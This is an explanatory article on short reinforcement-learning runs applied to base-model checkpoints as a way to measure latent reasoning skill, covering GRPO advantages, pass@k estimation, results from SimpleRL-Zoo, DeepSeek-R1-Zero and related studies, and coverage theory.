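# Short reinforcement-learning runs on base checkpoints as tests of reasoning and agentic skill

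## What is a short reinforcement-learning run on a base checkpoint?

A probe run is a short period of reinforcement learning (RL) that researchers apply to a language model to measure it. They test the model after this training because its performance may reveal skill that the original model had but did not show when simply given a question. The trained model itself is usually not kept.

Every language model starts with pretraining. Its developers feed it a vast body of text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. A model that has had only this training is a base model. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Russian search company, describes training on 17.5 trillion tokens of general text, 290 billion more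 to lengthen the documents that the model can handle, and a final 280 billion to develop reasoning and tool use. Late stages like this last one, which still train the model to predict text but use selected data, are called mid-training. Because of them, a "base model" of 2026 may well have been trained on many worked solutions. Pretraining takes a long time, so developers periodically save a copy of the weights. Each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that anyone with the file can test or train further.

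Base models make poor assistants, so developers normally train them further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce written example solutions. Reinforcement learning (RL) doesn't need example solutions. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a loop of sampling responses to a prompt, scoring each one, and changing the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. When a program does the scoring, by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running code against tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most developers do SFT before RL, but RL can also start straight from the base model. This is called direct RL, or zero RL in *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), and DeepSeek's R1-Zero model made it famous in early 2025.

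### Why prompting undersells a base model

A base model has learned to continue documents, and answering a question is only one way to continue one. Given an arithmetic problem, it may write a second problem, as a worksheet would. It may solve the problem but put the answer in the middle of a sentence, where the grading program does not check for it. Or it may answer correctly and then go on to a new question. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, had this last problem with Codex, an early code-writing model. They had to cut off its output wherever a new function or class began, because otherwise it kept writing more of them.

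The usual remedy is to put a few worked examples, or demonstrations, into the prompt. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) gave their checkpoints eight demonstrations because the models could not reliably follow a plain instruction to answer a question. A model's score then depends on the demonstrations, however. Yandex found that their quality and length could substantially change a base model's results in mathematics, and that the effect varied between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, a larger model in the same comparison, solved 38.1% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench with one demonstration in the prompt. With none, its scores stayed close to zero on a group of hard reasoning benchmarks that included LiveCodeBench. The weights were the same both times, but the sampling settings differed, so the demonstration may not account for the whole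 gap.

Adding more demonstrations until the score stops rising isn't reliable either, because on harder problems they can hold the model to shorter reasoning than it needs. Yandex drops them on harder problems for this reason. *No Second Run* (2026) tries several protocols on each base model and takes the best result. This helps, but it still finds only the abilities that at least one of the tested prompts can bring out.

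Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, whether by prompting, giving it tools or fine-tuning. A latent capability is one that prompting fails to show but that appears after modest further training or better elicitation. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have found such capabilities in models long after release. A latent capability can look exactly like an absent one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that two models can start fine-tuning with identical scores even though one needs only a little training and the other must learn the task from scratch.

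### One step of training

A common algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One step of it, for a single problem, goes like this.

1. The model writes a group of complete attempts at the problem. Each attempt is a rollout, and because sampling is random the rollouts differ.
2. A program checks each rollout and gives it a reward, typically 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else.
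3. The algorithm turns each reward R into an advantage A, by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation: A = (R − mean) / std.
4. It then changes the weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and rollouts with a negative advantage less probable.

Suppose that the group has 8 rollouts and 2 are correct. The mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The two correct rollouts lie 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones 0.25 below it, so the standard deviation is the square root of (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8, about 0.433. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. (This follows the formula in *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the size of the group. Software that divides by one less gives +1.62 and −0.54.)

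| Correct out of 8 | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Training therefore reinforces a rare success more than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as one of the method's biases, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on problems where nearly all the attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

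The top and bottom rows matter most for a probe run. If all eight rollouts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the group. *RePO* (2025) notes that this is typical of tasks that are far too hard or far too easy. *DAPO* (2025) drops such problems from the batch and samples others until the batch is full. Without some remedy, a run on problems that are too hard for an early checkpoint uses most of its computing time on groups that provide no learning signal, and a flat result then reflects the choice of problems at least as much as the model.

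In step 4, every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. The algorithm multiplies this advantage by the ratio of each token's new probability to its old one, and training pushes the total up. A limit on the ratio keeps each step small. With a limit of 20%, for example, once a token in a correct rollout has become 20% more probable, raising its probability further adds nothing to the total in that step. Many versions also include a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The algorithm doesn't distinguish the useful lines of a solution from filler, and it rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound derivation.

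The checker also rewards a rollout for ending and for putting its answer where the program looks. A base model that already solves some problems can therefore improve a good deal in the first steps just by learning to do these two things. Donoway and colleagues show in toy models that learning a format produces an early transient, separate from the learning of the skill itself. This early gain is partly useful for measuring latent capability, since bad formatting was one of the things hiding the skill. But *SimpleRL-Zoo* warns that requiring a rigid answer format, such as a box around the result, penalises exploration in base models that already struggle to follow instructions.

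### Counting rare successes

A single attempt will rarely distinguish a model that solves a problem one time in thirty from one that never solves it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. For example, Codex solved 28.8% of a set of Python problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

Drawing exactly k samples and checking whether any of them passes gives a noisy estimate. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the correct ones, c, and work out how often a random choice of k from those n would include at least one success:

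pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of choices in which every attempt is wrong. If 2 of 64 attempts at a problem are correct, the probability that both are among the 56 left out of a random choice of 8 is (56/64) × (55/63), or 0.764. So pass@8 is about 0.24, while pass@1 is 2/64, or 0.03. A benchmark's pass@k score is the average over all its problems.

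Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k, which gives 0.22 in this case, produces a biased estimate. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that for the proper formula, the attempts must be independent and n should be reasonably large relative to k. The sampling temperature, which sets how random the attempts are, also matters. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Pass@k is less sensitive than pass@1 to an occasional wrong answer, but it still depends on the settings used.

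### The proposal

The method is to take successive checkpoints from one pretraining run, give each the same short RLVR run, and test them again on problems that were not in the training set. The training problems, checker, group size and number of steps stay fixed. If a later checkpoint scores higher after its RLVR run than an earlier one did, the difference should come more from what pretraining added in between and less from how well each checkpoint happened to respond to a prompt. The score after the RLVR run is used as the measure of the checkpoint's latent capability.

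Benchmark design already uses similar reasoning, under the name "train-before-test". One model may beat another only because it has seen more tasks of the same type, so the tester gives both some relevant training before comparing them. The tester could use SFT, which takes less compute than RL. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives the main reason for preferring RL: on reasoning tasks, SFT on different sets of solutions can leave the same base model with substantially different scores, so the comparison depends on whose solutions the tester picked. In RLVR the model trains on its own attempts, though the tester still has to pick the problems, and that choice also affects the comparison.

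Keeping the run the same across checkpoints is also hard. If the software replaces problems that carry no training signal, as *DAPO* does, a weak checkpoint may need many more samples to fill each batch than a strong one, and will train on different problems. The same number of steps then doesn't mean the same amount of computing time or practice.

Bansal and colleagues ran the closest published experiment, applying direct RL to checkpoints of a model with one billion parameters. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the checkpoint solved about 2% of grade-school mathematics problems on the first attempt when given eight demonstrations. After RL, it solved about 18% with no demonstrations. But they trained every run until it stopped improving, so these were not short runs. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped most of their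 runs while scores were still rising. They gave many checkpoints of small chess-playing models 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL each, and later tried a mathematics model. However, they applied SFT before RL, so their results describe the combination. A low-compute, standard probe run in the strict sense would be brief, like most of Shen, Li and colleagues' runs, and would omit SFT, like Bansal and colleagues' runs.

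### What "latent" can mean

People who speak of a checkpoint's latent capability may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

**What can the model sample now?** This can be measured without training, by drawing many attempts from the untouched checkpoint and computing pass@k. Even a low figure, such as 2 successes in 64, is evidence that the model can sample a solution. Zero successes are harder to interpret, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 tries would fail all 64 attempts about 88% of the time.

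A probe run measures what a little training brings out. There is good reason to think that a little can be enough if the skill is already present. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. *Bits That Count* finds that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, sometimes no more than a single example. But a written example carries far more information than the one or zero that a checker returns, so a short RL run may miss skills that a short SFT run would bring out.

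The length of the run also matters. In one of Clay and colleagues' toy tasks, the model had to produce a particular film quotation and was rewarded only for getting it right. A model that already did so about 3.5% of the time made no visible progress for 40 steps and then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. If the researchers had stopped at step 30, they would have concluded that both models had failed.

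**What could long training build?** This kind of potential depends on the training as much as on the checkpoint. Clay and colleagues found that with denser rewards, which give credit for getting closer to the target, RL could teach behaviour that the starting model almost never produced. That behaviour can hardly be called latent. More training can also change how two models rank. In the SFT experiments of *No Second Run*, a model with a lower initial score but a higher aptitude for learning could overtake its rival after enough fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues warn that the ceiling of an RL curve can't be reliably identified from runs that stop before the curve flattens, and probe runs stop before then by design.

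## Why do some base models gain so much more than others?

R1-Zero, the model that made direct RL famous, came out of a very long run. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained it for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*). According to the paper's supplement, the run occupied 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. R1-Zero matters for probe runs because other groups then tried direct RL on other base models and got very uneven results. Some models improved enormously, while others of about the same size hardly improved or started repeating themselves.

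Anyone using a short run as a measurement has to know why gains differ so much between base models. A low score after RL could mean that the model lacks the skill. It could also mean that the training problems were too hard, the prompt didn't suit the model, or the model never tries a second approach when the first one fails.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The prompt described a conversation between a user and an assistant who first thinks and then answers, with the thinking and the answer in separate tags. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and proper use of the tags, and did not favour any particular way of reasoning.

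On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, average pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7%. On MATH, a collection of competition problems with five difficulty levels, accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90–95% and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose more slowly, from about 55% to about 90%. A much shorter run would probably have captured most of the gain on the easier levels but only part of the gain on the hardest.

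The attempts also grew longer, eventually running to thousands of tokens, partly because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Guo and colleagues report that both length and score jumped as a result.

DeepSeek also counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages. That may be right, but longer answers contain more words of every kind, and the spike came at about the time the length limit doubled.

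Researchers often call this kind of self-correction an "aha moment". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, looked for it before any RL. They gave V3-Base 500 MATH questions in DeepSeek's own prompt format, and some of the answers already included remarks like "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested produced similar remarks. Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero, but it didn't necessarily go with higher accuracy.

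The pretraining data make this less surprising. DeepSeek says it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the data's large share of mathematics and code gave V3-Base plenty of worked reasoning to learn from.

Liu and colleagues also question what the growing length means. Common implementations of GRPO divide each attempt's contribution by its length. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens then gets a quarter of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, so training does less to discourage long failures. Removing this division (along with the division by the standard deviation) kept wrong answers much shorter without hurting accuracy. But the bias can't fully explain the growth, because *SimpleRL-Zoo* also left out the division by length and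 answers still grew longer in nine of its ten models.

### Ten base models, almost one recipe

*SimpleRL-Zoo* is the broadest of the early comparisons. It applied GRPO to ten open base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters: six from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, two from Mistral, one from Meta's Llama series and one from DeepSeek. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from MATH and, for some models, GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The models were rewarded only for correct answers, not for format. The averages below cover six mathematics benchmarks, and all gains are in percentage points.

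| Base model | Training problems | Average before and after | Average gain | Gain on GSM8K | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | easy | 5.3 → 18.6 | 13.3 | 53.8 | 11.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | easy | 10.6 → 22.0 | 11.4 | 39.5 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | easy | 11.3 → 29.2 | 17.9 | 50.1 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | hard | 27.6 → 49.6 | 22.0 | 13.4 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | medium | 12.1 → 20.9 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 18.6 |
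| Qwen2.5-1.5B | hard | 18.5 → 36.1 | 17.6 | 18.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | hard | 40.3 → 55.2 | 14.9 | 3.5 | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | hard | 37.2 → 59.5 | 22.3 | 24.7 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | hard | 43.2 → 56.8 | 13.6 | 2.8 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | hard | 45.9 → 61.9 | 16.0 | 3.0 | 13.8 |

Every model improved. The Qwen models don't stand out in average gain, but they do on hard problems. With 32 attempts per AIME problem, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.2% before RL and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.3%. After RL, Llama still scored 0.2%, while Qwen scored 15.6%. A probe run should find this kind of hidden difference, but an easier test had already shown it. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, the Llama base model started at 13.6% and the Qwen base model at 64.6%.

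More than half of Llama's average gain came from GSM8K, compared with less than a twentieth of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored high on it. The models with the biggest gains on GSM8K were also trained on the "easy" set, which included GSM8K's own training problems. The "hard" set had only problems from the top three levels of MATH.

*SimpleRL-Zoo* used different problem sets for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B because using the same one would have handicapped one of them. On the hard set, Mistral-7B rarely earned a reward, and its answers grew longer without getting any better. Qwen2.5-7B did worse on the easy set than on the hard one.

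The gain also depends on how well the researchers prompted the base model when they measured its starting score. Llama-3.1-8B started at 13.6% on MATH500 with a plain prompt and no demonstrations, and RL raised its score to 23.0%. *OctoThinker* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured 20.8% for the same base model with four demonstrations in the prompt. From that starting point, the gain would be 2.2 points instead of 9.4.

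An even clearer case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. Mistral-Small-24B went from 31.7% to 78.8% on it after training only on mathematics. The model more likely learned to answer questions using knowledge it already had, since 8,000 mathematics problems can't have taught it law or history, though *SimpleRL-Zoo* presents the gain as generalisation. DeepSeek's figures fit this explanation, as V3-Base already scored 87.1% and R1-Zero scored only slightly more, 88.8%. Such a gain is weak evidence of better reasoning, and it will be smaller for a base model that already answers questions readily.

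*SimpleRL-Zoo* also used GPT-4o to search the answers for four habits: checking a result, backtracking from an error, setting subgoals and listing possible cases. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking went from almost no answers to about half. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, checking and listing cases became three to four times as common. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B used these habits heavily from the start and their use changed little, yet their scores rose by about 15 points. The two smallest Qwen models mostly learned to set subgoals.

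Mistral-7B's answers also grew longer, but the extra text was gibberish in a mixture of languages. So neither longer answers nor a higher score shows that a model has begun to check its work. Counting words like "recheck" and "wait" isn't reliable either. In DeepSeek-Math-7B, these words stayed rare throughout training while checking, as identified by GPT-4o, became more common, much of it without any such word.

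### Teaching Llama to backtrack

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) changed these habits directly to test whether they cause the gains or just tend to accompany them. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines some numbers by ordinary arithmetic to reach a target. For example, given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A model can succeed with very little mathematical knowledge if it keeps trying combinations.

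In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B went through the same 250 steps of RL with PPO, an older algorithm from which GRPO derives. Both models started with similarly low scores. At around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama. If the runs had stopped at step 25, the two models would probably have looked much the same.

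Before RL, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked far more often. Even Llama-3.1-70B, more than twenty times as large, did less of both. This matters because RL can only strengthen a behaviour that appears in some successful attempts.

Gandhi and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions before repeating the RL. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the solutions to display particular habits. Llama matched or overtook Qwen after training on examples that included backtracking. In two control conditions, the examples contained either no reasoning or placeholder text as long as the real reasoning. Llama reached only about 30–35% in both, so the extra length alone didn't explain the improvement.

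In the most informative variant, Llama was fine-tuned only on solutions that reached a wrong answer, and it did just as well as after correct ones. The examples can't have helped by supplying right answers, so Llama must already have been able to do most of the arithmetic. It lacked the habit of going back and trying something else. A probe run on the original Llama would have put its ability at 30%, although a little fine-tuning beforehand would have doubled that figure.

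One objection is that fine-tuning on Countdown solutions, even wrong ones, teaches the model how to search in Countdown. To address this, Gandhi and colleagues ran a second experiment with general mathematical text. They sorted documents from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages, by whether they contained the habits, and had a larger Qwen model rewrite both groups in the same question-and-answer form. Llama then trained on 8.3 million tokens from one group or the other. With the habit-rich text, it performed about as well as Qwen after RL, and with the control text it improved little. This is good evidence that the habits matter, though the groups may have differed in other ways, since pages that show someone backtracking probably contain harder problems. It also shows that a small amount of text is enough, less than a millionth of a 10-trillion-token pretraining run.

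A base model probably needs to use habits such as checking its work and backtracking only often enough for the run to sample and reward them, which depends on the number of samples as well as on the model. Mistral-Small-24B almost never did either, but it still had one of the largest gains in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Its training drew 8,192 attempts per iteration, so a habit that appears in one attempt in a thousand would still turn up about eight times. Gandhi and colleagues call the habits necessary for this kind of improvement, which seems too strong, at least if it means that a base model must use them often.

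The kind of fine-tuning done before RL also makes a large difference. *SimpleRL-Zoo* fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on general instructions and answers, then ran RL. The final average score was 49.6% without fine-tuning, 38.9% with 200 steps of it, and 34.0% with 4,000. Fine-tuning on ordinary short solutions to math problems also limited the model's performance, and the model then checked its work less during RL.

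### What mid-training changed

Wang and colleagues tried to make Llama respond well to RL by giving it more pretraining of the right kind. They began by repeating the comparison between Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, this time on MATH problems. Qwen improved on every benchmark. Llama typically wrote an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores barely rose overall, and its GSM8K score fell.

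Next they gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on various mixtures, followed by the same RL. Several ingredients made a difference:

- The choice of mathematical web text mattered most. A carefully filtered collection called MegaMath-Web-Pro led to large gains in RL. Another, FineMath-4plus, led to small ones and left the repetition in place.
- Long worked solutions with self-correction raised the results further but made RL unstable, with sudden drops in score.
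- Making 1% of the mixture instructions and conversations helped the model benefit from short worked solutions, but the advantage appeared only after about 200 steps of RL.

Changing the prompt and raising the length limit in stages kept the unstable runs going for longer. So whether a base model responded to RL depended partly on these settings, not only on its weights.

One of their results directly supports the case for probe runs. In a longer mid-training run, they saved checkpoints at 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. The 70- and 100-billion-token checkpoints had similar scores when prompted with demonstrations, which is the usual way to test a base model. After RL, the 100-billion-token checkpoint did better, so the extra training had added something that did not show up in the usual test.

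Wang and colleagues trained their final models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion more in three versions, with long solutions, short solutions or both. At 3 billion parameters, the version with long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5-3B after RL. Before RL, it had the lowest average of the three on the four main benchmarks, at 23.5% against 25.5% for the short version and 27.3% for the mixed one, but RL put it slightly ahead of both. At 1 billion parameters, it stayed slightly behind.

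However, the long solutions came largely from DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, which had already been through extensive RL. Llama was still a base model, but it had learned from the output of an RL-trained model before its own RL began. Its good result after RL therefore doesn't show that web text alone would have been enough. Wang and colleagues list doing without such solutions as future work.

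### Family, size, data and prompt

Qwen and Llama differ in both architecture and pretraining data, most of it undisclosed, so comparing them can't show why one gains more from RL. Experiments that retrained Llama on different text, while keeping its architecture and size fixed, produced a model that responded to RL about as well as Qwen. Changing the data can therefore be enough to close the gap, but it is less clear which property of the data is responsible. Gandhi and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning habits fairly well, but only in one game and on models of 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues changed mathematical knowledge, answer format and reasoning habits together.

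Liu and colleagues also found that Llama-3.2-3B gained very little from RL, and that it gained much more from RL after further pretraining on mathematics. But their mathematics text came from FineMath, the same family of data that helped so little in *OctoThinker*. The two groups used different prompts, versions of GRPO and amounts of added text, and any of these could explain the disagreement.

Model size has some effect. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek reports that it first tried direct RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and got no meaningful improvement on AIME. These models began repeating themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters all gained substantially, and DeepSeek advises others to use large models. However, it also reports a success at 7 billion. Qwen2-Math-7B,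 a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 after about 10,000 steps of direct RL, compared with 7.9% for the version its developers had fine-tuned in the ordinary way. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before the first reasoning models and so couldn't have learned from their output. There is evidently no fixed minimum size, and a small model with enough mathematics in its pretraining can do what a larger general one does.

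The choice of problems may account for part of Llama's poor reputation. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on levels 3 to 5 of MATH, the same range that made Mistral-7B collapse in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, and saw much the same symptoms. The larger Llama-3.1-8B improved without trouble when trained on easy problems with a simple prompt. None of these studies tried that setup on Llama-3.2-3B, so it isn't clear how much of its failure on MATH was due to the model itself. The prompt alone can also change a starting score a lot. Liu and colleagues got averages from 0% to 38.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B by changing the template.

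Work on newer models has not settled the question. *Where and What to Reward* (2026) ran RL on Qwen3-4B-Base and, for comparison, on a model from a second family, Llama-3.2-3B. It used the instruction-tuned version of Llama because the base version doesn't follow instructions reliably. Llama gained less than Qwen on tasks with checkable answers. Its MATH500 score started at 43.6% and ended between 42.6% and 47.8% across four training recipes. Using the instruction-tuned version was sensible for a study of rewards, but the results don't show how the Llama base model would have responded. The choice also suggests that published results lean towards base models that already follow instructions reliably.

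Better evidence would come from models with fully known training data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* controls the data by adding reasoning examples at different stages of training. Adding them during pretraining raised results by 19% on average, and more SFT later couldn't fully make up for leaving them out. Some benefits of high-quality pretraining data appeared only after SFT. Probe runs are meant to detect latent effects like this, though here SFT revealed it rather than RL. For direct RL, *Olmo 3* (2025) provides a base model with open pretraining and mid-training data, and RL problems that its developers checked against both. Researchers can look up what such a model was trained on, whereas they have to guess for Qwen or Llama.

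Successive checkpoints from one pretraining run share an architecture, a size and most of their data, which avoids several of these difficulties but not all of them. If the developers start adding conversations or worked solutions to the training data between two checkpoints, the later one may do much better after RL because it has picked up a habit of answering or backtracking, even if its mathematical ability has hardly changed.

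## How early in pretraining does reinforcement learning start to work?

Reinforcement learning (RL) can start to work very early in pretraining. Bansal and colleagues used it to get a large gain in grade-school mathematics from a one-billion-parameter model after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. By comparison, DeepSeek's V3-Base, the starting point for R1-Zero, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. But another group found that a seven-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from RL after 34 billion tokens.

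The number of pretraining tokens is therefore a poor guide to when RL starts to work. RL needs a model that sometimes solves the training problems, and how early a model can do that depends on the pretraining text and the problems.

### When a group of rollouts carries a signal

GRPO learns about correctness only from groups in which some rollouts succeed and others fail. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p, and that the G rollouts in a group are independent. All of them succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance that the group carries a signal is whatever remains:

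P(signal) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 32 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.2% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 27.5% | 47.4% |
| 0.1 | 57.0% | 96.6% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The formula is symmetric, so a problem that the model solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), one model fell to a 2% success rate during RL, and about 85% of its groups of eight carried no signal. *DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as medium difficulty if at least 80% of its groups are mixed. By that standard, a run with 32 rollouts per problem can make good use of problems that the model solves 5% to 95% of the time. With eight rollouts, the range shrinks to 18% to 82%.

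A benchmark average can't simply be put into the formula, because p varies between problems, and two checkpoints with the same average can give RL very different amounts of signal. If a checkpoint solves every problem 2% of the time, it scores 2%, and 48% of groups of 32 will carry a signal. If it solves one problem in 25 half the time and never solves the rest, it also scores 2%, but only 4% of the groups will carry a signal.

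*Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the region where success rates are close to zero the "dead zone". This zone has no sharp boundary. With 512 problems per batch, 32 rollouts per problem and a 0.1% success rate on each, about 16 groups per step would still provide a training signal. When a group contains a single success, standard GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of about +5.6, so the model learns a lot from it, even if it was a lucky guess. If the solution was sound, the success rate on similar problems may rise, which makes more groups informative at the next step. This feedback probably explains why some runs stay flat for a while and then improve suddenly.

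*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that checkpoints from its RL runs performed worse when a larger share of problems had no correct rollout, with a correlation of −0.86. This fits the formula, but it is weak evidence that the missing signal causes the poor performance, because a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

### Coverage

Theorists use the word "coverage" for how much probability a base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, define a coverage coefficient:

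C = the maximum, over problems x and answers y, of π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

Here π_base(y | x) is the probability that the base model responds to x with y, and π* is the best model that training could produce, given a penalty for drifting from the base model. Suppose a problem has one good response, which the base model gives with probability 1/1,000 and π* gives almost every time. C is then about 1,000, which is also the average number of attempts the base model needs for its first success.

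Foster and colleagues prove that an algorithm must draw at least on the order of C samples, unless it checks a sizeable fraction of all possible answers. The drift penalty caps this requirement, because it limits how far the ideal model can differ from the base model. In the proof, a single hidden response earns the reward. An algorithm can sample from the base model until that response turns up, which takes about C attempts. It can also change the weights blindly and sample from the changed models, but the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. A clever algorithm can reduce how many answers it has to check, but not how many it has to draw. This saves little in RLVR, because checking an answer usually takes much less compute than generating it.

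The theorem applies to a simplified model, similar to a network in which only the last layer is trainable, and the proof uses a single problem. In a real run, learning to solve one problem can help with another, so the theorem is a better guide to an isolated hard problem than to a varied training set.

Pretraining generally improves coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study this with a measure that depends on the number of attempts N:

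Cov_N = P[ π(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N ]

Cov_N is the share of answers y, drawn from a reference distribution π such as the pretraining data, to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability that π gives them. Lower is better. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a low Cov_N is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the best, to work. For GRPO, they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary.

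Cov_N can only fall as N grows. A checkpoint may therefore have poor coverage at 10 attempts per problem and good coverage at 1,000, so the point at which RL starts to work depends partly on how many attempts are sampled. The theory also assumes that the pretraining data contain good answers. If they don't, there is little reason to expect more pretraining to help.

Small improvements in prediction can produce a sudden change in how well RL works. Suppose a model must get 20 critical choices right to solve a problem. If it makes each choice correctly 70% of the time, it solves the problem about 0.1% of the time. This rises to about 1% at 80% accuracy per choice and about 12% at 90%. With 32 rollouts per group, the share of groups that give RL a learning signal rises from under 3% to 31% and then 98%. Real problems have more than one solution, and choices aren't independent, but the example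 shows why a checkpoint that responds strongly to RL may come fairly soon after one that barely responds.

### A billion-parameter model, checkpoint by checkpoint

Bansal and colleagues pretrained their own model so they would know how much mathematics its training data contained. They note that this is hard to measure for open models with public checkpoints, which are often trained on trillions of tokens of internet text. They used 50 billion tokens from DOLMino, a dataset assembled for the last stage of training OLMo 2, an open model. About 20% was mathematics, 5% was scientific papers and 2% came from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Most of the rest was selected web text and FLAN, a set of tasks phrased as instructions.

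They trained copies of each checkpoint in three main ways: direct RL, SFT on one written solution per problem, and SFT followed by RL on the same problems. The problems resembled GSM8K in the easier experiment and mostly MATH in the harder one. Each RL step used 512 problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. A correct answer earned the full reward, and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1, so the model could learn the format even when all 32 rollouts for a problem were wrong.

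Direct RL raised the 4-billion-token checkpoint's GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%, even though the checkpoint had been pretrained on only four tokens per parameter. A common rule of thumb, called Chinchilla-optimal, is about 20 tokens per parameter. By 10 billion tokens, direct RL did better than SFT alone on pass@1 and about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though the model never trained on a written solution during RL. Direct RL also raised pass@32.

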